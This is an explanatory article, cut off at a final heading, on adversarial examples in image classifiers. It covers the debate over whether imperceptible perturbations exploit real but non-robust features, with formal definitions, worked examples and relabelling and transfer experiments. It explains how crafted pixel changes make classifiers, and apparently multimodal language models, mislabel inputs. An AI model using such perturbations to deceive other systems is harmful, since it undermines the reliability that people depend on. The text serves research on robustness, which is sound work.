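# Are adversarial examples intelligible behaviour? Predictive image features that people cannot see

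## Adversarial examples and the claim that they make sense

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly, usually on purpose, so that a classifier changes its answer while people see no relevant change. The term dates from 2013. Researchers at first took such images as a sign that neural networks had not learned what their test scores suggested. But experiments published in 2019 suggested that many of the alterations change patterns that people cannot see but that do go together with the label in ordinary images. Some therefore say that the network is responding sensibly to real evidence. Whether they are right depends partly on experiments and partly on older philosophical questions about what counts as evidence, a mistake or an explanation.

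### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "dog", "cat" or "aeroplane", from a fixed list. A digital photograph is a grid of points, each with three numbers for the intensity of red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format, each number takes one of 256 values. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, and the last layer produces a score for every label. The network returns the label with the highest score. *Deep learning*, a review article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), illustrates this with a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog, which scores 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon" and 0.4 for "white wolf".

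How a network scores an image depends on the weights in those sums. According to LeCun and colleagues, a typical network of the time could have hundreds of millions of weights. Nobody sets them by hand. Engineers collect a large set of images and attach the correct label to each. They run an image through the network and measure how far its scores are from the desired ones. An algorithm then calculates, for each weight, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower this error, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this over many small batches of images until the average error stops falling. Nothing in the procedure specifies which patterns the network should use to choose a label. To identify cats, it may come to rely on pointed ears, the texture of fur, or anything else in the pixels that lowers the error.

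A network could also lower its error by, in effect, memorising the training images. Engineers therefore measure its performance on a test set, a collection of labelled images not used in training. A high score means that the weights work for new images of the same general kind, but it does not show which patterns the network uses. Some of those patterns may have to be fine ones. LeCun and colleagues point out that a good classifier must give the same label to two Samoyeds in different poses and settings, even though their pixels may have little in common. It must also give a different label to a white wolf whose picture is nearly identical, pixel for pixel, to a picture of one of the Samoyeds.

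### From panda to gibbon, and from dog to cat

A perturbation is the change added to the input. It consists of one number, positive, negative or zero, for each intensity in the image. Researchers keep it within a stated size limit, usually written ε, as a stand-in for what people can notice. In one common version, no intensity may change by more than ε, so a limit of 4/255 allows each to move by at most four of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Another version limits the overall length of the perturbation, calculated like a distance in geometry, so some pixels may change more if others change less.

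In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found barely visible or invisible perturbations that changed the answers of every network they studied. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". In one demonstration, a varied set of photographs were all classified as "ostrich". As they observed, a change too small to see cannot turn one kind of object into another, so one would expect a network that does well on its test set to give the same answer. Random noise has a much weaker effect. On a collection of handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, while perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, fitted to the network, made it wrong every time.

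Many later writers reproduce or describe a picture from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, labelled correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most .007 on the network's scale, which is about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon", a small ape, although the two photographs look the same to a person.

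Goodfellow and colleagues use arithmetic to explain how many changes, each too small to see, can add up to a large change in a network's score. Suppose a network forms a weighted sum of an image's *n* intensities, with weights of average size *m*. If each intensity shifts by ε, and all the shifts push the sum the same way, the sum changes by ε × *m* × *n*. The total effect grows with *n* even though the limit on each shift stays the same, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels already has 3,072 intensities.

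The rest of the discussion uses a simpler case. A network correctly labels a photograph "dog". Someone adds a perturbation within the size limit, and the network labels the altered photograph "cat", although people still see the dog. The altered photograph is a targeted adversarial example. In the notation of *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), it is an image *x′* such that ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) is the class the attacker picked. Here *f* is the network, *x* is the original photograph, ε is the size limit and the picked class is "cat".

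That definition leaves open whether "cat" is a mistake, because researchers dispute whether the network has gone wrong and by what standard. Much of the literature treats the answer as a mistake from the start. The 2013 and 2014 papers both say that networks "misclassify" the altered images, which is a natural word to use, since the picture shows a dog.

Later networks have the same weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes published defences that stronger attacks then broke. Even classifiers trained specifically to resist perturbations remain vulnerable. In the comparison *VanillaBench* (2026), such classifiers correctly label between 50 and 84 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs, but between 26 and 64 per cent when an attacker may shift each intensity by up to 4/255.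 Multimodal language models, which accept images along with text, are vulnerable too, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) traces their vulnerability to the component that encodes the image.

### A façade, or patterns people cannot see

Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples to show that a classifier can do excellently on its test set without having learned the concepts behind the labels. They compared what it has learned to a "Potemkin village", a facade with nothing behind it, because it works on naturally occurring images but fails on images that hardly ever occur. They also thought it unreasonable for a network to change its answer over differences finer than 1/255 of the full range, since an 8-bit image discards differences that small. On this view, when the network labels the altered dog "cat", we learn that its grasp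 of "dog" was shallow but nothing about cats.

Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that an adversarial example made for one network often changes the answer of another, even when the second has a different number of layers or learned from different images. This fits poorly with the idea of a hollow front, because if each network's failures were its own accidents, they should not coincide so often. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the same point about ordinary software, where programs that different people write in haste will all have bugs but are unlikely to have the same one. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that networks trained for the same task end up computing similar functions. Their reply leaves open what in the images makes those functions similar.

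In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the networks have all found real patterns in the images. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use any feature that correlates with the correct label, whether or not people can see it. Some features, such as the shape of an ear, still predict the label after a small perturbation. Others do not, and an attacker can exploit these "non-robust" features. They write that a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Their most striking evidence is that networks trained on images whose labels looked plainly wrong to people still labelled ordinary images correctly at rates far above chance.

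In the running case, the claim is that photographs of cats contain, besides whiskers and slit pupils, regularities too faint for people to notice. The perturbation adds some of these to the photograph of the dog without changing anything a person can see. When the network answers "cat", it is responding to something that does tend to accompany cats. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon because the surprise comes from comparing the network's features with the ones people use. They allow in the same paper, and again in their published reply to Nakkiran, that adversarial examples can also arise in other ways.

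The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), describes a debate between extremes, in which critics held that the features must be accumulated random noise and defenders held that they are real patterns in the data. He takes a position between the two, but he took the experiments seriously. His preprint *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls it an "unavoidable conclusion" that the features do more than reflect noise in a particular training set, and that they help to predict the labels of natural images although people cannot recognise them.

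### The argument in four steps

It is a short way from there to the thought that the network's behaviour makes sense. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. The perturbation changes features that predict the label. What someone added to the photograph of the dog is a pattern that, in ordinary photographs, goes with the label "cat".
2. To respond to such features is to track information. If the pattern makes it more probable that a photograph shows a cat, then a network whose answer varies with the pattern is picking up information about cats.
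3. So the output is no malfunction. The network handles the altered photograph in just the way that brings it success on ordinary ones.
4. So the behaviour is intelligible. The answer "cat" stops being baffling once we know what the network responded to.

Ilyas and colleagues argue at length for the claim about prediction. They lean towards the claim about information when they write that classifiers use any available "signal", and their title, which denies that adversarial examples are bugs, suggests that nothing has malfunctioned. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the same account and draws that conclusion more openly, saying that training worked too well and that the program it produced has nothing wrong with it.

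Each step requires something that the previous one did not. Experiments on networks and images can show that a feature predicts a label. Calling the feature information about cats also requires a view of what it takes for one thing to carry information about another. Saying that the network has not malfunctioned requires a standard of correct working, which could be the label a person would give, the animal that was in front of the camera, or the classifier's intended purpose. A person could accept that the added pattern predicts "cat" in ordinary photographs and still think that the network got this photograph wrong.

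Ilyas and colleagues, whose paper supplies the first premise, seem to reject the conclusion. They call non-robust features "incomprehensible to humans" in their abstract, and later add that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Whether they do reject the conclusion depends on what "intelligible" means.

### Three senses of "intelligible"

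If a vending machine drops a can when someone kicks it in the right spot, we can explain the can by pointing to the kick. The machine also drops a can when someone inserts a slug, a worthless metal disc with the weight and width of a coin. Beyond citing the slug as the cause, we can explain why the machine responds to it. The mechanism releases cans in response to weight and width because these are normally the marks of a coin, and the slug has both. If the mechanism instead tested how well the metal conducts electricity, which customers cannot feel, a slug that passed would get a can for the same sort of reason, but someone who handled the slug and a coin could not tell why the machine accepted the slug.

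These cases separate three things that people may mean when they call a piece of behaviour intelligible.

Behaviour is intelligible in the *causal* sense if we can name the property of the input that produced the output. For the altered dog image, we must identify what about the perturbed pixels changed the answer from "dog" to "cat". Saying that the whole perturbation did it is a start, but it hardly names a property. The property need not have any connection with cats, so the kick is enough for intelligibility in this sense.

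Behaviour is intelligible in the *evidential* sense if the output is what a system that treats that property as evidence would give. A network treats a pattern as evidence for "cat" if its weights raise the score for "cat" when the pattern is present, and it has those weights because the pattern went with that label in training. The slug case is intelligible in the evidential sense even though a slug is not a coin, so an output can be intelligible in this sense and still be false.

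In another sense, *human grasp*, behaviour is intelligible if people can perceive the property or learn to use it. People cannot perceive conductivity with their bare hands, but they might learn to use it by practising with a meter. Attackers deliberately keep perturbations too small for people to see the features in the photograph of the dog, but people might be able to pick those features out if someone magnified them or trained people to look for them. Buckner connects this sense with the satisfying feeling of having understood, which many philosophers regard as the goal of inquiry. He argues that if people can never grasp non-robust features, explanations that mention them are unlikely to produce that feeling.

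When Ilyas and colleagues call the features incomprehensible, they mean that people cannot understand them. The four-step argument, which relies on prediction and information, concerns the evidential sense of "intelligible". Someone can therefore accept both without contradiction, provided that "intelligible" keeps its evidential sense in the argument's conclusion.

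## What a non-robust feature is

The first premise of the four-step argument is that the perturbation changes features that predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues define "feature" and "predict" precisely, which makes the premise testable. However, their definitions include some features that nobody would want to count, and they do not establish whether people could understand the features.

### Usefulness and robust usefulness

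The definitions cover two labels at a time, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, which in the running example can stand for "cat" and "dog". A feature is any function *f* that takes an image *x* and returns one number. (From here on, *f* stands for a single feature rather than a whole network.) Examples of features include the brightness of one pixel, a weighted sum of all the pixel intensities, and a measure of how furry the image looks.

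A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than zero.

E is the average over a population of labelled images. The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label. Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one, so that multiplying a feature by ten does not make it more useful. If cats and dogs are equally common, a feature's usefulness is then its correlation coefficient with the label, which cannot exceed 1.

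Robust usefulness is the same average under attack:

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ greater than zero.

Here δ is a permitted perturbation, and the minimum means that the attacker picks, for each image, the δ that harms this feature most. A robust feature still correlates with the label after this attack. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images, but under attack its average falls below zero, so it tends to indicate the wrong label.

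Neither formula involves a network or a human observer. The definitions depend on people only through the choice of which perturbations to permit, and a feature that is non-robust under one size limit may be robust under a smaller one.

Because the formulas are averages, a useful feature can still indicate the wrong label in an unaltered photograph. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary network with one trained to resist perturbations on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 of them, and the resistant network alone was right on 2,140. When the researchers removed the finest detail from those 2,140, the ordinary network got up to 31.8 per cent of them right, which suggests that the detail had misled it. Any two networks will disagree on some images, so the counts do not measure the effect exactly. The researchers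 also transplanted the fine detail onto other photographs, but this transferred the wrong label in only 0.17 per cent of pairs. Whatever misled the network therefore depended on the fine detail and the rest of the image together, as a function of the whole image can.

### Why ordinary training does not favour robust features

A simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and returns the sign of the total. In the simplest version of training that Ilyas and colleagues describe, the error to minimise is minus the average of *y* times this total. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each feature lowers the error by its weight times its usefulness. Robust usefulness is not part of the calculation. Real networks minimise more complicated errors, but ordinary training also computes those errors without an attacker.

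In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the permitted perturbation of each training image that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered image rather than the original. Relying heavily on a feature that an attacker can reverse therefore raises the error that training minimises.

### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial population in which a non-robust feature predicts the label better than a robust one. Suppose each "image" consists of 101 numbers and has a label *y*, which is either +1 or −1. One number, the strong feature, equals the label 95 per cent of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other hundred are weak features, each varying around a mean of 0.3*y* with a standard deviation of 1, so the sign of any one of them matches the label only about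 62 per cent of the time.

Averaging the weak features cancels most of their independent variation. The average still has a mean of 0.3*y*, but its standard deviation is only 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9 per cent of the time. After scaling, its usefulness is 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.95, compared with 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the strong feature.

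Suppose an attacker shifts every number by 0.6 against the label. The mean of each weak feature moves from 0.3*y* to −0.3*y*, its mean for the other class. Where the strong feature matched the label, it moves from *y* to 0.4*y* and keeps its sign.

| | Strong feature | Average of the weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Right on unaltered images | 95% | 99.9% |
| Usefulness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Right after the shift | 95% | 0.1% |
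| Robust usefulness | 0.30 | −0.95 |

The shifts are harmful because of their direction. If a coin toss decided whether to add or subtract 0.6 for each number, the average would still be right about 99.5 per cent of the time. Their size also matters. If the limit were 0.2, the average would keep a robust usefulness of about 0.32 and would count as a robust feature.

A classifier can use both kinds of feature. The best combination for unaltered images follows the average unless the average is very close to zero, and is right about 99.95 per cent of the time. But if the attacker shifts the weak features, this combination is right less than 1 per cent of the time.

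Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier for this population faces the same trade-off. Its accuracy under attack cannot exceed nineteen times its ordinary error rate, so a classifier that is right on 99 per cent of unaltered images is right on at most 19 per cent of attacked ones. An attacker can take a cat whose strong feature is right and shift only its weak features, making them typical of dogs. No classifier can tell this cat from an unaltered dog whose strong feature happens to be wrong, because both have a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of dogs. Any classifier that labels such attacked cats correctly must therefore mislabel these unusual dogs, and the cats are nineteen times as common as the dogs.

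How far this model applies to photographs is disputed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attacker in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples. It considers an input whose strong feature was wrong from the start, so that after the shift every number indicates the other class. But even when the strong feature is right, the shifted numbers taken together are far more typical of dogs than of cats, and the input remains a "cat" only because the model stipulates it. In the running case, by contrast, people have a reason to keep the old label because they can see a dog in the picture.

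*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that in the standard image collections, pictures of different classes lie too far apart for a permitted perturbation to turn one into the other, so the clash between attacked cats and unusual dogs does not arise. The paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" for image classification, which means a classifier that is both accurate and robust may well exist.

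Ordinary training need not find a robust classifier, even when one exists. Ilyas and colleagues draw a two-dimensional case in which one boundary separates the classes perfectly even under attack, but standard training settles on another that is just as accurate and not robust. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves something similar for a small neural network. Its artificial images consist of patches, a few with a strong robust feature, comparable to a cat's ear, and many with a faint non-robust one. Ordinary training mainly picks up the faint features, and adversarial training strengthens the network's learning of the robust ones. The result depends on the assumption that there are enough faint features to outweigh the strong ones. Li and Li point out that ordinary training can produce a robust classifier for linear classifiers and simpler data.

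### Distances in the data and distances chosen for people

A classifier can be vulnerable even if it uses only two measurements. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which the images of each class form a Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The two clouds share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes their shape, and their centres lie at μ and −μ. The classifier estimates μ and Σ from examples and picks the class under which a new image *x* is more probable, which depends only on the sign of *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹μ. When the measurements vary independently, Σ⁻¹ divides each one by its variance, so a measurement that hardly varies within a class can get a large weight.

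For example, suppose a coarse measurement averages +10 for cats and −10 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 10, and a fine one averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The coarse measurement alone classifies 84 per cent of images correctly, the fine one 98 per cent, and the two together 98.7 per cent. The classifier gives the coarse measurement a weight of 10/100 = 0.1 and the fine one a weight of 1/0.25 = 4. An attacker who can move each image by a distance of 2 lowers the accuracy only to 98.4 per cent by moving it along the coarse measurement, but to 9 per cent by moving it along the fine one.

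These two moves are equally long by the attacker's measure of distance, but the coarse one covers a fifth of a standard deviation and the fine one covers four. Statisticians call distance measured relative to the data's own spread Mahalanobis distance. Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability to a mismatch between the two measures. They prove that, for a given total variance, the error an attacker penalized for distance can add is smallest when the clouds are equally wide in all directions, so that the two measures differ only in scale.

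The theorem is looser than this summary. It defines error as how improbable the classifier finds the altered image, and its formula for the added error contains Σ but not μ. A narrow direction therefore increases the "vulnerability" even when cats and dogs do not differ along it and moving an image along it never changes the label. The mismatch produces a non-robust feature only where the narrow direction also separates the classes, as the fine measurement does.

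In this model, adversarial training leaves the estimated centres unchanged but makes the estimated clouds rounder. The classifier then treats the fine measurement as noisier than it is and relies on it less. Ilyas and colleagues regard this as adding a human preference to the training, because nothing in the data justifies relying on the measurement less. Two images that are close by the size limit, which is chosen to suit people, can be far apart when distance is measured by what distinguishes cats from dogs.

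### Ensembles and containments

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. He used only the trucks and frogs and considered only linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixel intensities. A perturbation can change a linear feature by the same maximum amount in every image, so the feature's robust usefulness is its usefulness minus that amount. In the worked example, robust usefulness is 0.95 − 1.90 = −0.95 for the average of the weak features and 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for the strong one.

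Goh first examined the main directions in which the photographs vary, one at a time. Those with fine patterns were both less useful and less robust than the others, and none of the directions seemed to be useful but non-robust. He then built useful, non-robust features by combining directions in two ways.

An *ensemble* is a sum of many non-robust features, each nearly useless alone but sufficiently independent of the others. The average of the hundred weak features is one example. Each feature contributes a little to the prediction, and an attacker reverses the prediction by shifting all of them. Goh considers ensembles closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

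A *containment* mixes a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. For example, we can add a number unrelated to the label to the strong feature from the worked example. This number has the same variance as the strong feature, but a permitted perturbation can move it by six standard deviations. After scaling, the sum has a usefulness of about 0.64, all of it due to the strong feature. Its robust usefulness is about −4, almost entirely because of the useless number, so the sum meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature.

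In the running case, such a feature might add the pointedness of the ears to a faint flicker in the corner of the picture that is unrelated to any animal. An attacker can reverse the sum by changing the flicker alone. The perturbation has then changed a feature that predicts "cat", as the first premise of the argument requires, but it has added nothing that tends to accompany cats. The inference to "the network is picking up information about cats" would fail, because the attacker changed the flicker and only the ears predict "cat". Such a mixture may also exist only because the network adds the two together, which would make it an artefact of the network.

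Goh calls this a flaw in the definition. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that the definition includes containments, but say their experiments with systematically shifted labels rule out containments as the explanation of their results. The premise therefore depends on those experiments, not on the definition alone. Goh left finding a short definition that separates ensembles from containments as an open problem.

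### Non-robust, imperceptible, incomprehensible

Ilyas and colleagues call the features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible". In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) wrote that people generally cannot recognise or interpret such features, and called this a "side-effect" of their brittleness. Both statements infer from a feature's brittleness that people cannot recognise or understand it. A feature is *non-robust* if permitted perturbations reverse its correlation with the label. It is *imperceptible* if people cannot tell its value by looking at the image. It is *incomprehensible* if people cannot grasp it by any means, including measurement, description and practice.

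There is a good argument for part of the inference. Suppose people cannot see any of the permitted perturbations. If one of these perturbations reverses a feature, the image still looks the same, so people cannot have been seeing that feature. Non-robust features are then imperceptible, at least for changes of that size.

This assumption usually holds, but not always. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 images within the usual limit of 8/255 and showed people the images that fooled their best network. They estimate that about 10 per cent of attacked images no longer fit their original labels for human viewers. In those images, the perturbation had changed something people can see, even though it was within the limit. The network was adversarially trained, and attacks on such networks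 mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the exception may be rarer for perturbations like the one in the running case.

Even where the supposition holds, it follows only that the feature is imperceptible. The average of the hundred weak features is non-robust, and a person might see none of the shifts, but anyone who has read its definition understands it completely and could calculate it by hand.

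Photographs contain comparable features. Camera settings and file compression leave traces in the pixels that people mostly cannot see. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 networks that turn images into lists of numbers for use in other tasks. From the numbers alone, a simple classifier could often recover how strongly an image had been compressed, and the traces could change which object a classifier recognised. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) explains that networks pick up these traces because they help to predict a picture's subject. In a large collection of captioned photographs, for instance, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players.

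Stojnić and colleagues also created such a link on purpose by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varying how often its training images had that setting. As the link got stronger, the trained network did better on test images with the same link, but a strong link made it do worse on ordinary ones. The network was using a signal that people cannot see but engineers can name, measure and remove, so imperceptible features can still be comprehensible. Stojnić and colleagues did not test whether worst-case perturbations reverse these traces, but blurring the training images made networks less sensitive to them, which suggests that small pixel changes would be enough to reverse the traces.

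"Brittle" can also mislead by suggesting that a feature breaks under any disturbance. The definition concerns only the worst permitted perturbation, and Mouton and colleagues note that a feature can fail that test without being fragile in other respects. For five collections of medical images, they trained networks to rely only on non-robust features, then tested them on images with blur, noise, compression and similar damage. The networks did only slightly better than chance in four collections, but still did well in the fifth, which consists of chest X-rays for diagnosing pneumonia.

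Robust features are not necessarily ones that people use, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time on images made to set it against another, but this alone shows little because one classifier in each pair had to match the person's choice. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The gap may be smaller on everyday photographs because these images were chosen to be divisive, but the classifiers evidently rely on something other than what people use.

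The phrase "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible" may still describe the particular features that networks use, but the definition alone cannot settle whether it does. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that these features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. In its experiments, a classifier that could learn only from non-robust features still did well above chance on images in which only robust features were useful. If that is right, some of what looks like noise in a perturbation is related to patterns that people may be able to recognise in a stronger form.

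## Training a network on images that look mislabelled

If the perturbation that makes a network call a dog a "cat" contains something that correlates with cats in ordinary photographs, another network should be able to learn to recognise cats from it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training new networks on perturbed images whose labels look wrong to people, then measuring how well those networks labelled ordinary images.

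### How the experiment works

The experiment starts with a network trained normally on correctly labelled images. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues pick a target class and search, in a hundred small steps, for the perturbation that most raises the probability this network assigns to that class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation's overall length is limited to 0.5, with each intensity measured from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each intensity by about 2.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They then replace the correct label with the target, so a photograph of a dog perturbed towards "cat" is labelled "cat".

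A new network, starting from random weights, is trained only on these relabelled images. It is then tested on the usual test photographs, unaltered and correctly labelled.

In the random-label dataset, each image's target class is chosen at random from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, including the correct one, so about one image in ten keeps its correct label. A picture of a dog is still no more likely to be labelled "dog" than any other class, so a network that used only what people can see would have nothing to learn and would score about 10 per cent.

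In the shifted-label dataset, a fixed rule gives every class the label of the next class on the list. In CIFAR-10, birds are labelled "cat", cats "deer", deer "dog" and dogs "frog".

Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, cat, bird and insect. The new networks labelled these shares of the unaltered test images correctly:

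| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret, because its ten classes are equally common and guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Of the 203 ImageNet classes that make up Restricted ImageNet, 118 are breeds of dog. If the test images are spread evenly over those classes, a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58 per cent of the time. A network would not learn to do this from the relabelled data, since random labels are equally common and shifting the labels gives the dogs' large share to another class. Even so, 64.4 per cent on Restricted ImageNet is less impressive than it seems when compared with a one-in-nine chance of guessing correctly.

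### Why the shifted labels matter more

In the shifted-label version of CIFAR-10, every image labelled "dog" is a photograph of a deer with a perturbation added. A network that learned only from what people can see would associate the label "dog" with antlers and thin legs. It would label an ordinary photograph of a dog "frog". The better it learned, the closer its accuracy on ordinary photographs would come to zero. A network that learned from the perturbations would instead associate "dog" with the patterns the original network uses to recognise dogs. If ordinary photographs of dogs contain the same patterns, it would label them correctly.

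The new network could learn from both the visible features and the perturbations. On the test photographs it gave the correct label 43.7 per cent of the time and the shifted label 16.2 per cent of the time, while the other eight labels averaged about 5 per cent each. The shifted label was about three times as common as the average for the other wrong labels, so the visible features had some influence, though less than the perturbations.

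The features from which the network learned the correct labels must be non-robust, because robust features still indicate the original class after the perturbation and so go with the wrong label in this dataset. The same reasoning also rules out Goh's containments, such as the sum of pointed ears and a meaningless flicker, as an explanation. As Engstrom and colleagues explain, the perturbation would change only the flicker, which is no help in classifying ordinary photographs. The new network would learn to rely on the flicker and to associate the ears with the wrong animal.

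Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change under such small perturbations. A new network trained on the resulting shifted-label dataset gave the correct label only 5.8 per cent of the time and the shifted label 65.5 per cent of the time, which is roughly what we should expect if it learned from visible features. The result also rules out the possibility that neighbouring classes on the list look alike enough for pictures of deer to teach a network something about dogs.

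### Removing the non-robust features

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on images without those features should produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" dataset to test this. For each training image, say of a dog, they picked another training image at random and altered it until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same numbers as it did for the dog. They labelled the result "dog". The last layer computes its scores from those numbers alone, so the new image contains what this network uses to recognise the dog. Its other features should come from the random starting image and have no systematic connection with the label.

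They then trained new networks on these images without any attacker. For comparison, they made another dataset in the same way but matched the images to an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, both unaltered and attacked, with two limits on the length of the perturbation.

| Training | Unaltered | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
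| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images produced a good part of the robustness that adversarial training produces, though far from all of it. Vulnerability therefore depends on both the training images and the training method. Engstrom and colleagues add that they never meant to attribute vulnerability to the images alone, since some architectures (ways of arranging a network's layers) may be unable to learn the features in question.

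The images in the comparison dataset still look mostly like the random pictures they started from, so most of them also seem mislabelled. A network trained on them nevertheless got 87.7 per cent of ordinary test images right.

### Transfer between networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer because different networks compute similar functions. The functions may be similar because the networks have learned the same non-robust features. If so, the architectures that learn most from one network's perturbations should also be the ones that its adversarial examples fool most often.

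Ilyas and colleagues made a shifted-label dataset with ResNet-50, a widely used network, and trained five architectures on it. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same five architectures. The architectures that learned more from the dataset were also easier to fool. This remained true when they counted an attack as successful only if the network predicted the attacker's target class.

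In Nakkiran's results too, networks learned more from perturbations that transferred more often. In his version of the shifted-label experiment, perturbations limited in overall length transferred to a newly trained network 82.5 per cent of the time, and a network trained on them labelled 33.2 per cent of test images correctly. When he instead limited the change to each intensity, the figures were 52.1 and 23.7 per cent. He also constructed perturbations that hardly ever transfer, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the correct labels.

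Five architectures are a small sample, however, and the correlation has more than one explanation. Networks may share features because the photographs contain them, or because the networks process photographs in similar ways.

### Leakage from robust features

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments, with replies, which Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) introduce in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, even commentators who began as sceptics replicated and extended the findings. But they did not all accept the explanation.

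In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) argues that robust features may partly explain the random-label result. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and that a perturbation can change by at most 0.1. The feature is robust, but it doesn't help predict the random labels until the images are perturbed. Each perturbation pushes it slightly towards the assigned label, so images labelled "cat", half of them cats and half dogs, now average 0.1, and images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A classifier that learned from this small difference that higher values mean "cat" would classify every ordinary cat and dog correctly without using any non-robust features.

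To measure the leak, Goh took ten robust features, one for each CIFAR-10 class, from a simple linear classifier. He then trained another linear classifier on the random-label dataset using only these features, and it labelled 23.5 per cent of test images correctly, well above chance. This figure is a lower bound, because more complicated robust features might leak more. Goh compares it with a total of 88 per cent, but that is the result for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues also made a random-label dataset with an adversarially trained network, and a new network trained on it still got 25.2 per cent right, which is another sign of leakage.

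On the shifted-label dataset, Goh's classifier scored 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the shifted labels partly for this reason. In their example with the cat and dog labels swapped, cats labelled "dog" have a value of 0.9 and dogs labelled "cat" have a value of −0.9, so a classifier wrongly learns to associate positive values with dogs. The push of 0.1 is far too small to prevent this. Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7 per cent. The random-label figure is higher but is weaker evidence.

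### Copying the original network

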